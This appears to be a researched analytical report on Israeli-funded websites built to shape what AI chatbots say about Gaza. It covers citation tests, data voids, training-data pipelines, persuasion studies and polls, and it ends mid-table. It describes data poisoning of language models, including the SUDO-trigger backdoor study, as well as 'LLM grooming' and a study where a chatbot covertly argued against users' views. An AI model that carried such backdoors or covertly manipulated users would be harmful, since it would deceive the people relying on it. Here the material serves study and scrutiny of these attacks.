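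A page can do fairly well at every stage and still go uncited in most answers, because it has to pass all of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot searches nine times out of ten, and that Hanover then has an even chance of appearing in the results, of having a passage selected if it appears, and of getting a link if one is selected. Its overall chance of a citation is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11%.

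### The published tests

Politico ran the first known tests of Hanover for its report of 14 August. It found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the site in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026), an article in CTech, Calcalist's English-language site.

Drop Site tested Clock Tower X's websites in July. The fullest available account of the results is another website's partial repost of Drop Site's article, so some details are less certain than the others here. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) and YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) both describe the same main question as the repost, so it is unlikely to have been made up there. Neither outlet appears to have repeated the test.

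| Published | Tester | Network | Chatbot | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2026 | Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Wording not given | No citations |
| 25 April | Axios | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT | A search on Israel and Hamas, in wording from one of the sites | No citations |
| 28 July | Drop Site | Clock Tower X | Perplexity | "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" | Answered "Yes", with Allyvia as top source |
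| 28 July | Drop Site | Clock Tower X | Copilot | Wording not given | Cited the sites |
| 14 August | Politico, via CTech | Hanover | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Questions on Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Both cited Hanover |
| By 21 August | The Jerusalem Post | Hanover | Perplexity | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Relied heavily on Hanover |
| By 21 August | The Jerusalem Post | Hanover | Claude, Gemini, Grok | Same question | No citations; Grok used no sources |
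| 21 August | Novara Media | Hanover | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | Similar questions | No citations |

Perplexity cited one of the networks in three of the four tests that included it, ChatGPT in one of four, and Claude in none of three. This fits with Perplexity running a search for almost every question, but the difference could be luck. If Perplexity and Claude were equally likely to cite these sites, three citations across their seven tests would all come from Perplexity about 11% of the time.

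Novara Media attributes the earlier positive tests to Piro, while The Jerusalem Post and CTech both attribute them to Politico. Novara is almost certainly mistaken. The difference matters because Piro, unlike Politico, sells visibility in chatbots and so has an obvious reason to report success.

Responsible Statecraft summarised Drop Site's findings more strongly, writing that some chatbots "frequently" cite Clock Tower X's websites without flagging the Israeli link. It gave no count, and the evidence in the repost, one question to Perplexity and a general statement about Copilot, is not enough to support "frequently".

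News headlines conflict on whether the effort worked. Drop Site's headline ends with "It's Working", whereas the headline of Wullman's (2026) Hebrew article for Ynet, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* ("A fictitious institute and hundreds of articles"), states that the effort failed. According to the article's subheading, even official sources admit the results so far are far from impressive, but it doesn't specify whether they meant chatbots' answers or public opinion. Porath's October headline called the whole effort "flailing". The tests in the table are compatible with either view.

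The list of chatbots known to have cited the material didn't grow after August. On 2 October, YAC News still named only Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT. YAC News discloses that Claude helped research and draft the unsigned article, so it is better as a guide to what others had published than as independent evidence.

### Why the testers got different results

The wording of the question probably explains some of the difference. The Jerusalem Post's question nearly copied a Hanover headline, while Novara said only that its question was similar to the earlier ones. But a close match doesn't always produce a link. Axios borrowed wording from one of Clock Tower X's sites and got no link to any of them.

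Drop Site also asked a question that favoured the site it was looking for. YAC News gives the title of one Allyvia article as "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel". A search based on the word "beneficial" is likely to bring up pages that list benefits. Asking whether the United States should cut military aid to Israel would address much the same policy but could bring up quite different pages.

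The timing of the tests also matters. The Washington Examiner and Axios ran theirs months before Drop Site did, when the websites were newer and search engines may have collected fewer of their pages. Chatbots could have become less likely to cite Hanover after Politico exposed it, because AI companies then had a reason to demote the site and articles about the exposure began to compete with its pages.

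Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this kind of publicity. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its answers. Nobody has confirmed that a company responded this way to the Hanover reports. The Jerusalem Post, which credits Politico with the first report, still found Perplexity relying on the site, so Perplexity probably didn't block it straight away. Perplexity could have blocked it before Novara's test, or Novara may have got different search results.

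A chatbot can give different results when asked the same question again. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude searches the web through another company's infrastructure, which can produce different results at different times. Chatbots also write new search queries for each question, and a small change in a query can bring up different pages. The user's location and choice of model may also affect the results. The Jerusalem Post, Novara and the Washington Examiner did not report which model versions they used or how many times they asked each question.

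### What a few runs can show

If a chatbot cites Hanover in a fixed share p of its answers to a question, and each run is independent, the chance of seeing no citation in n runs is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, finding no citations is compatible with any rate p that would produce that result at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none with a citation | Highest rate still compatible |
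|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Axios' single search therefore rules out almost nothing. A reporter who asked the same question 20 times and never saw Hanover still couldn't exclude a rate of about one answer in seven. At that rate, many people asking a popular question would see Hanover.

A single positive result is equally weak evidence of how often a chatbot cites the site. One citation in one run rules out only rates below 5%. If Perplexity cites Hanover about half the time, it would be quite normal for The Jerusalem Post to see a citation and Novara to see none.

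Reporters are also more likely to publish positive results. If a chatbot cited Hanover for only 5% of questions on Gaza, a reporter who tried 20 such questions would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one citation. An article that mentioned only the successful question would make a rare event look common. The available accounts of the positive tests don't give the number of failed attempts, which readers need to judge how common citations were.

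These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. If a chatbot stores and reuses its search results, 20 runs in one afternoon could amount to only a few separate searches. A tester should spread the runs over several days.

### Data voids

A data void is a search for which few good pages exist. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, when people were worried about ordinary search engines. A search engine ranks whatever pages it has, so if the only page on a subject is misleading, that page comes first. A chatbot that gets its sources from the search may then repeat the page's claims with confidence.

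In an earlier audit, NewsGuard tested chatbots on ten false claims. It described them "stumbling into data voids where only the malign actors offer information", as quoted in TechBriefly's *AI chatbots spread falsehoods in 33% of answers* (2025). Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly found in a working paper that NPR cites that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

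Much has been written about Gaza, but a data void can still exist for a narrow question about a well-covered subject. One example is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's report *What Is Zionism? How the Research Measures It* (2026). Encyclopaedias and universities would rank above it for a question about what Zionism is, but it might come first for a question about how Zionism is measured.

Many of Hanover's headlines are narrow in this way. Novara Media mentions one about whether Hamas accounts for deaths that Hamas caused. News organisations and the UN have published a lot about deaths in Gaza, but rarely under that heading. The army question is similar, because it is based on a slogan and most serious publications don't discuss armies in those terms. This is probably why that question produced the clearest citation of Hanover.

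NPR and NewsGuard ran the best recent test of how chatbots handle state propaganda, though it didn't include Israel. In mid-July 2026, researchers asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. They compared the answers with results from four search engines.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a falsehood less often than the search engines did, with a search counted as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI answers also linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. None of the tests of Hanover included a comparison with ordinary search. If Google shows a user the same Hanover page, the chatbot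 hasn't made that user more likely to come across it, although its summary may have made the page more persuasive.

These encouraging results probably overstate how well chatbots would handle Hanover. NewsGuard had a fact-check for each of the 15 stories, so chatbots usually had something to find. Hanover mostly arranges accurate figures in a misleading way, and fact-checkers rarely write about that. Google objected to the test, arguing that such questions are rare and that some of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

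In NPR's test, state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. This suggests that bad sources affect answers, but the sites may not have caused the failures. If a story has little reliable coverage, Claude will find more state-aligned pages and have less information to debunk it with, so those pages would appear more often in failed answers even if Claude ignored them.

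### Did chatbots mention the funding?

Drop Site also asked several chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org, one of Clock Tower X's websites. According to the repost, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli operation. Perplexity and Copilot, the two chatbots that Drop Site found citing the websites, did not. The number of runs was not published, so the split could easily change if somebody repeated the test.

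This was an easy test, because the user had named the site, which gave the chatbot a reason to look into it. A search for Paxpoint by name would also bring up news articles about Parscale's programme. The three chatbots that mentioned Israel may have relied on those articles rather than on the legal notice at the foot of the page.

In an ordinary conversation, the user asks about Israel, and the site is only one of several sources. YAC News writes that Perplexity's answer on military cooperation didn't indicate that a foreign government had paid for Allyvia. Even less has been reported about Hanover. The Jerusalem Post reported that Perplexity relied on the site, but didn't say whether Perplexity told the user who funded it. CTech's account of Politico's test doesn't mention this either.

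Such omissions are likely, because the passage that best answers a question about famine or war crimes won't normally contain the legal notice. Hanover's longer explanation of its funding is on a separate page, which a chatbot is unlikely to open unless someone asks about the publisher.

A clearer notice would help only if it reached the model. *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026), an article for the news outlet Zeteo, describes another Israeli-funded website, IsraelFact, which published at least 119 articles in a month under headlines phrased as questions. Its notice, "Israel pays for this site," is much plainer than Hanover's, and a model that received it could hardly misunderstand it. A comparison of how often chatbots mention each site's funding would be useful, but none seems to have been published.

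Chatbots can warn users about a source when they have information about it. In NPR's test, ChatGPT told the user that figures for a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Meta AI did worse with a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France, presenting it as a French magazine's reporting and casting doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph. Wack thought a caveat was better than none but doubted that one so far down was much of a defence. An answer that repeated Hanover's figures at length and mentioned Israel only at the end would have the same weakness.

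### The missing experiment

Counting citations can't show whether Hanover changes what chatbots tell people. To measure that, someone would have to ask chatbots the same questions with Hanover available and with it blocked, and compare the answers.

The testers should choose the questions in advance, so they can't keep only the interesting ones. Some should closely match Hanover's headlines, and others should cover the same subjects in the words people normally use. A third set, on subjects Hanover has never covered, would show how much answers vary for unrelated reasons. *Influencing the AI Source Layer*, a blog post by projectosint on investigating the case, recommends putting the same neutral question to several systems. That would reveal differences between chatbots, but the testers would also need to ask each one many times to separate those differences from chance.

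The testers would alternate between the two conditions over the same days, because the news from Gaza and the search results both change. They would save the search results and the passages as well as the answers, to see at which stage Hanover was excluded when a chatbot didn't cite it. People who didn't know which condition an answer came from would then score it on specific points, such as whether it mentions the arrest warrants against Israeli leaders and whether it describes starvation as established, disputed or unproven.

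Suppose the share of answers stressing that no court has reached a verdict is 30% with Hanover available and 20% with it blocked, an estimated effect of ten percentage points. The testers would need about 290 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. They would need more in practice, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

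Blocking Hanover moves another page up in the search results. If that page belongs to an Israeli ministry or to Clock Tower X, the answer may hardly change, and Hanover would seem to have no effect even if chatbots cited it constantly. A third condition that blocks all the known Israeli-funded sites would address this and come closer to measuring what Israel got for its money across the contracts.

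The hardest part of the experiment for outsiders is blocking Hanover. Asking a chatbot to ignore the site would put its name into the chatbot's context, which could change the answer. Anthropic's search tool for developers lets a customer exclude websites, but answers produced with it may differ from those people see in the app. Testers could also save one set of search results, remove Hanover's passages and have a model answer from both versions. This would isolate the effect of the passages, but it wouldn't show how often a live search finds them. AI companies could run the whole experiment much more easily on their own systems.

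The work would still be manageable. Asking 50 questions 20 times in each of two conditions would produce 2,000 answers per chatbot. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines* ran 1,600 queries and checked the answers by hand.

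## Whether the material reaches training data

The chatbots' links to Hanover and to Clock Tower X's sites came from searches. Nobody has shown that a model has also learned from either network during training. However, Clock Tower X's sites have reached a public archive that many developers draw on, which is an early step towards inclusion in training data.

### From web page to model

A program called a crawler first has to fetch the page. Common Crawl, the non-profit that runs the archive, publishes a new crawl about once a month. Each crawl has roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). That is only part of the web, and the crawler favours sites that many others link to, so it may visit a new site rarely or not at all. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, or help them by publishing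 a list of every page. The crawler saves a page's raw code without running its scripts, so if a script loads the article, the archived copy won't include the article's text.

Developers then throw away most of what they collect. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Typical filters remove adult sites, lists of keywords and pages full of repeated lines. Some developers also score pages by how much they resemble a textbook or an encyclopaedia. These filters mostly depend on a page's form, so Hanover's long, footnoted reports would probably pass them more often than ordinary spam would.

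Next comes the removal of duplicates. FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, has a typical method. Its software splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and turns these into 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If the pages share a fraction *s* of their five-word runs, the chance of that is:

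1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two pages that share 75% of their runs have a 77% chance of matching. For pages that share 30%, the chance is below one in a thousand. This step would remove most slightly altered copies of a single article, but it would keep nearly all of Hanover's reports, because their text mostly differs even though they share a template.

FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that Common Crawl saves in six different months could appear in the dataset six times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, but only 58 million after removing repeats across the whole collection.

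Finally, the developer decides how much web text to mix with books, code and licensed material. Large companies also run their own crawlers. NoonPost points out that OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages it may train on and a separate crawler for ChatGPT's search. A page can therefore reach OpenAI's training data without passing through Common Crawl, or appear in ChatGPT's search results without becoming training data.

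Even then, one page changes the model only slightly. Developers later train the model on conversations, which can change how it handles political questions. A page could pass every step and make no noticeable difference to the model's answers.

### Drop Site's 912 captures

Drop Site had Claude Fable, an AI model, search Common Crawl for Clock Tower X's sites, and its reporters checked a sample by hand, according to Correio do Brasil. The search found 912 captures between January and June 2026. The four most captured sites were Paxpoint (220), Allyvia (158), Fact Signal (108) and Cognitura (106), according to NoonPost. The other sites account for the remaining 320.

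A capture is one saved copy of a page, so the 912 captures may include several copies of the same article. If the crawler saved the same pages in all six monthly crawls, there could be as few as 152 pages. Common Crawl's index also lists failed requests and redirects, which a careful count would leave out. Each crawl contained about 2 billion items, so the sites made up roughly one item in 13 million.

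To show why the archive matters, Drop Site wrote that Common Crawl supplied 80% of GPT-3's tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. That is roughly Common Crawl's share of the text OpenAI collected, but OpenAI sampled some sources more heavily than others, and Common Crawl made up only 60% of the text GPT-3 trained on. GPT-3 is also six years old, and the leading companies no longer publish such figures.

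Drop Site then asked chatbots questions that did not seem to trigger a web search, to test whether the models had been trained on the sites' material. It found the strongest signs of this in Gemini and Copilot, some in Perplexity, and none in ChatGPT or Claude. According to the Quincy Institute, disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis of the chatbots and the training data said the campaign was working.

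These tests are weak evidence that the material reached training data, because a chatbot can search the web without showing that it did. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates news sites, reports in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Perplexity and Copilot both rely heavily on search, so hidden searches could explain at least some of what Drop Site saw.

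Clock Tower X's arguments are also common elsewhere. Israeli ministries and pro-Israel groups have written about the benefits of military cooperation for decades, and a model could have learned the same points from them. Clock Tower X began posting in October 2025, so a model whose training data ended before then cannot have learned anything from its sites. A convincing test would check whether a model without web access produces wording that appears only on Clock Tower X's sites.

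Drop Site's count ended more than a month before Hanover's burst of publishing in August, so it doesn't include the site. Nobody seems to have published a later search of Common Crawl that does, although the index is free and the search would take a few minutes. The crawler first picked up Clock Tower X's sites early in 2026, about three months after they began posting. At the same pace, Hanover would have appeared around November. Articles exposing Hanover may have made it easier for crawlers to find by linking to it.

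### The Pravda network

The best-studied similar case is Pravda, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. They republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own articles, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

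A month later NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that Pravda had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time, and seven cited Pravda articles, according to The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian opinion site. Links like these are evidence that the chatbots retrieved Pravda articles when answering, though many accounts took the results as proof that Pravda had got into training data.

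DFRLab looked more directly for evidence of training. It first counted how much propaganda Common Crawl had saved. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article to see whether the model would continue the article word for word. A base model has not yet been trained for conversation and only continues the text it is given, so it is more likely than a chatbot to reproduce text it has memorised.

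| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge, a group of pro-China websites | Mostly empty shells, because scripts load the text | No |
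| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release about an Iraq War documentary | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |
| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Not tested, because most of it is newer than the model |

The RT result is strong evidence that Meta trained the model on that article or on copies of it. The failure with Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Meta could have trained on those pages without the model being able to reproduce them. DFRLab took the failure as a sign that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily reach a model. That is true, but this failure may not be an example of it.

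DFRLab also predicted that so much Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on Russian foreign policy. Its tests don't support that much confidence. They measured whether models could recite articles, but a model that can recite an article about biolabs from its first sentence might still reject the article's claim when a user asks about it. The researchers also had no suitable model for testing Pravda material itself.

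Researchers also dispute why chatbots repeat Kremlin claims. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. The chatbots repeated disinformation in about 5% of their answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%. The researchers found little evidence of grooming and thought the references to these sites more likely reflected data voids, where better sources are missing.

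The gap between 33% and 5% arises partly because NewsGuard asked only about stories it already knew Pravda had spread, some of them obscure. Answers can also improve as better sources appear. When a writer for the University of Technology Sydney later tried two of NewsGuard's stories on ChatGPT and Copilot, both chatbots called them false and linked to fact-checks (UTS, 2025). The chatbots did well on well-known events from the start. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, every leading chatbot except China's DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity, according to Lawfare.

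GDI chose subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Russia's Defence Ministry did not claim this until July 2026, so the models almost certainly got it from a search. Asked eight times, Mistral sometimes stated the claim as fact and sometimes found no evidence for it.

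Grooming and data voids are less opposed than the debate suggests, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing an event that no reliable source has covered. The two explanations still predict different effects for Hanover. If voids are the main cause, its effect should be largest on narrow questions that few others have written about, and smallest on whether Israel has committed war crimes. The evidence so far favours this view, although 13 prompts are too few to rule out some effect from training.

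### The study of 250 poisoned documents

Drop Site cited an October 2025 study to argue that Clock Tower X's sites could matter even if they are only one item in 13 million. According to a partial repost of the article on another website, Drop Site wrote that about 250 malicious documents are enough to create a "backdoor" in a language model of any size. DFRLab used the same study to argue that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "very large" models.

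The study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. In the main experiment, they trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used more text for larger models, training the largest on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

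The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each began with part of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

To measure this, they compared the model's output with and without the trigger, using a quantity called perplexity:

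perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because many words are easy to guess, while random tokens have very high perplexity. A large jump in perplexity after the trigger means the attack worked.

Poisoning with 100 documents did not work reliably, but 250 documents worked at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Success in this experiment depended much more on the number of documents than on their percentage of the data. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison.

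This result doesn't support Drop Site's inference, because every training document that contained the trigger followed it with gibberish. The researchers could therefore add billions of ordinary pages without giving the model a counterexample.

Gaza is the opposite case. Suppose a training set has 5 million documents about it (an invented figure). Hanover's 124 reports would be 0.0025% of them, and other people would have written nearly all the rest. If the developer doubled the number of other documents, Hanover's share would halve, whereas a hidden trigger isn't diluted in this way.

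Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data, whereas a real website would first have to be crawled and pass the filters. Their documents made models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler change than altering what a model says about a war. The researchers cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Their largest model was small by current standards, with about one-thirtieth as many parameters as the Llama model that DFRLab tested.

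The study is more relevant to subjects that almost nobody else writes about. A few dozen pages could make up most of a model's training data on an invented phrase or an obscure organisation. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy was such a subject until August, but the training data for a model trained today would also include the articles exposing it.

### State media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues provide better evidence on opinions in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of wording shared with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged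 from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the state's wording reached the dataset through other websites that repeated it. A propaganda site's own captures may therefore be a poor measure of its reach. If bloggers and partisan news sites copied Hanover's reports, the copies could matter more than the 124 originals. The copies would also lack the legal notice unless the people who made them kept it.

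To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted state news, another on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same subjects, and a third on a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then compared each version's answers to political questions with the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

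This is the closest published experiment to what Israel's contractors might hope to achieve, and it shows that a few thousand articles can change a model's political answers. But the conditions strongly favoured an effect. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so the new articles had little competition, and they were concentrated at the end of its training. Training on random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, though by less, so part of the effect didn't come from propaganda. Hanover publishes in English, the language with the most competing text, and the experiment used 6,400 articles, more than 50 times as many as Hanover published in August.

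The researchers found signs of the same influence in commercial models, which completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media between 3% and almost 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models described the government more favourably where the media were less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single result is conclusive, but together the results make a good case that state media affects models. They think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional, a by-product of governments publishing a great deal for free.

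English is harder to dominate. Li and colleagues found that state media of all kinds made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, compared with 17.8% of pages in Uyghur. Within the English state media, the share from outlets whose governments control what they publish rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because other outlets left. Multiplying the shares gives controlled outlets about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. Editorially independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%, with the sharpest drop after late 2024, when many publishers began to block crawlers.

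The withdrawal of independent publishers helps anyone who gives text away, including Piro and Clock Tower X. They still face large competitors, some also state-funded. The English dataset has 3.58 million pages from Qatar, whose main state outlet, Al Jazeera, covers Gaza intensively and is often very critical of Israel. Those pages cover every subject and more than a decade of crawls, so they aren't directly comparable with Drop Site's 912 captures, but there are far more of them.

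Researchers could use the same phrase-completion method to test future models for Hanover. They would pick distinctive sentences from the reports, give a model the first ten words of each and count how often it supplied the rest. AI very likely wrote most of Hanover's text, so another model might complete some of these sentences correctly without having been trained on them. The researchers would need to run the same test on a model trained before August 2026 for comparison. They could also adapt the Llama 2 experiment by training an open model on Hanover's 560,000 words and asking it about Gaza before and after. If even this concentrated training barely changed the answers, a few captures in Common Crawl would be very unlikely to change them.

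## Effects on public opinion and possible safeguards

Citing Hanover doesn't necessarily change the substance of a chatbot's answer, and a changed answer may not change a reader's opinion. There is good evidence only that chatbots cited the site. The main sign that it changed an answer is Perplexity's heavy reliance on it in The Jerusalem Post's test. No published study has measured whether readers changed their minds, so any estimate of this effect has to come from experiments on other subjects.

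### What experiments on persuasion have found

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest relevant experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. Afterward, people in one of those groups each had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

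The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects equal about 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two answers. If the groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin, but the true covert effect could still be close to zero.

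Short experiments have mostly tested open persuasion and found large effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the humans, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

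Elections are harder to influence, but chatbots have also shifted voters' preferences somewhat. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which American voters talked to a partisan chatbot for about six minutes. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one.

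Velez and colleagues argue that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that evidence of AI persuasion in ordinary life has not matched the strong results in studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

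### Arguing a case and citing a slanted source

A chatbot told to argue a case picks the evidence for one side and answers the user's objections. A chatbot that finds Hanover in its search results has no such instruction and usually combines the site's passage with passages from other sources. The user may also read one answer and leave.

The number of facts seems to matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI systems' advantage to how quickly they supplied large amounts of information. Coached human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. A single Hanover statistic in a long answer gives the reader far less one-sided information than the AI systems supplied in the study's conversations.

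A single written message can change opinions, though less than a conversation with a chatbot does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than single messages with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a difference of about 3 to 3.6 percentage points. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. An ordinary chatbot answer is similar in form to the study's messages, but those were written to persuade.

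Two other studies disagree about whether a chatbot can persuade people just by informing them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a large persuasive effect when researchers told a model to argue for a side, and none when the conversation was informational. The result for informational conversations was precise enough to rule out any effect as large as the minimum the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

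*Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, removed the instruction to persuade but still let the AI offer facts and counterarguments about a conspiracy theory. Belief in the theory fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the AI was told to persuade. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI was told to argue without evidence.

The most likely explanation is that one-sided information persuades people even when its tone is neutral. Most facts about a false conspiracy theory count against it, while an ordinary conversation about politics probably includes points for both sides. If so, Hanover matters most when a chatbot takes most of its answer from the site, as may happen on a narrow question that few others have written about.

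The short AI summaries above search results are the closest match to a chatbot's answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that these summaries can affect opinion. The researchers suggested that a summary could work as an anchor, a first impression that influences how people judge what they read next.

Hanover's average effect on public opinion is probably tiny, even if it persuades some readers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of American adults ask a chatbot about Israel in a year, that Hanover changes the slant of the answer for 5% of them, and that each of these people moves by two points. Average opinion would move by 0.20 × 0.05 × 2, or 0.02 points, although Hanover would have affected the answers given to about 2.7 million people. If each of them moved by 21 points, as in the open conversation, the average would still move by only about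 0.2 points.

A direct test would show one group answers written with Hanover's passages and another group answers written without them, then ask both for their views straight away and again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, the test would need about 39,000 people in each group. Asking for people's views beforehand and using a finer scale would reduce that number considerably.

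### American opinion of Israel

Israel was losing support in the United States well before Hanover appeared. In February 2026, *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* (Vigers, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that Americans no longer sympathised more with Israelis than with Palestinians, mainly because independents had moved towards the Palestinians. By April, 60% of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, according to a Pew survey cited by Axios. In July, *US support for Israel slips as Democrats grow more critical* (Associated Press, 2026) described a "dramatic erosion" of support in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

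More recent polls show no recovery. On 5 October, Smeltz and El Baz (2026) published the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' results in *American Favorability of Israel Drops to Record Low*. Americans gave Israel an average of 44 on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), the lowest since the council began asking in 1978. Democrats' average fell from 52 to 30 in four years. In November, the Economist and YouGov surveyed 1,623 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Fraction of Americans see Israel as a US ally*.

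| Poll | Measure | Earlier | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Unfavourable view of Israel | 53% (a year earlier) | 60% |
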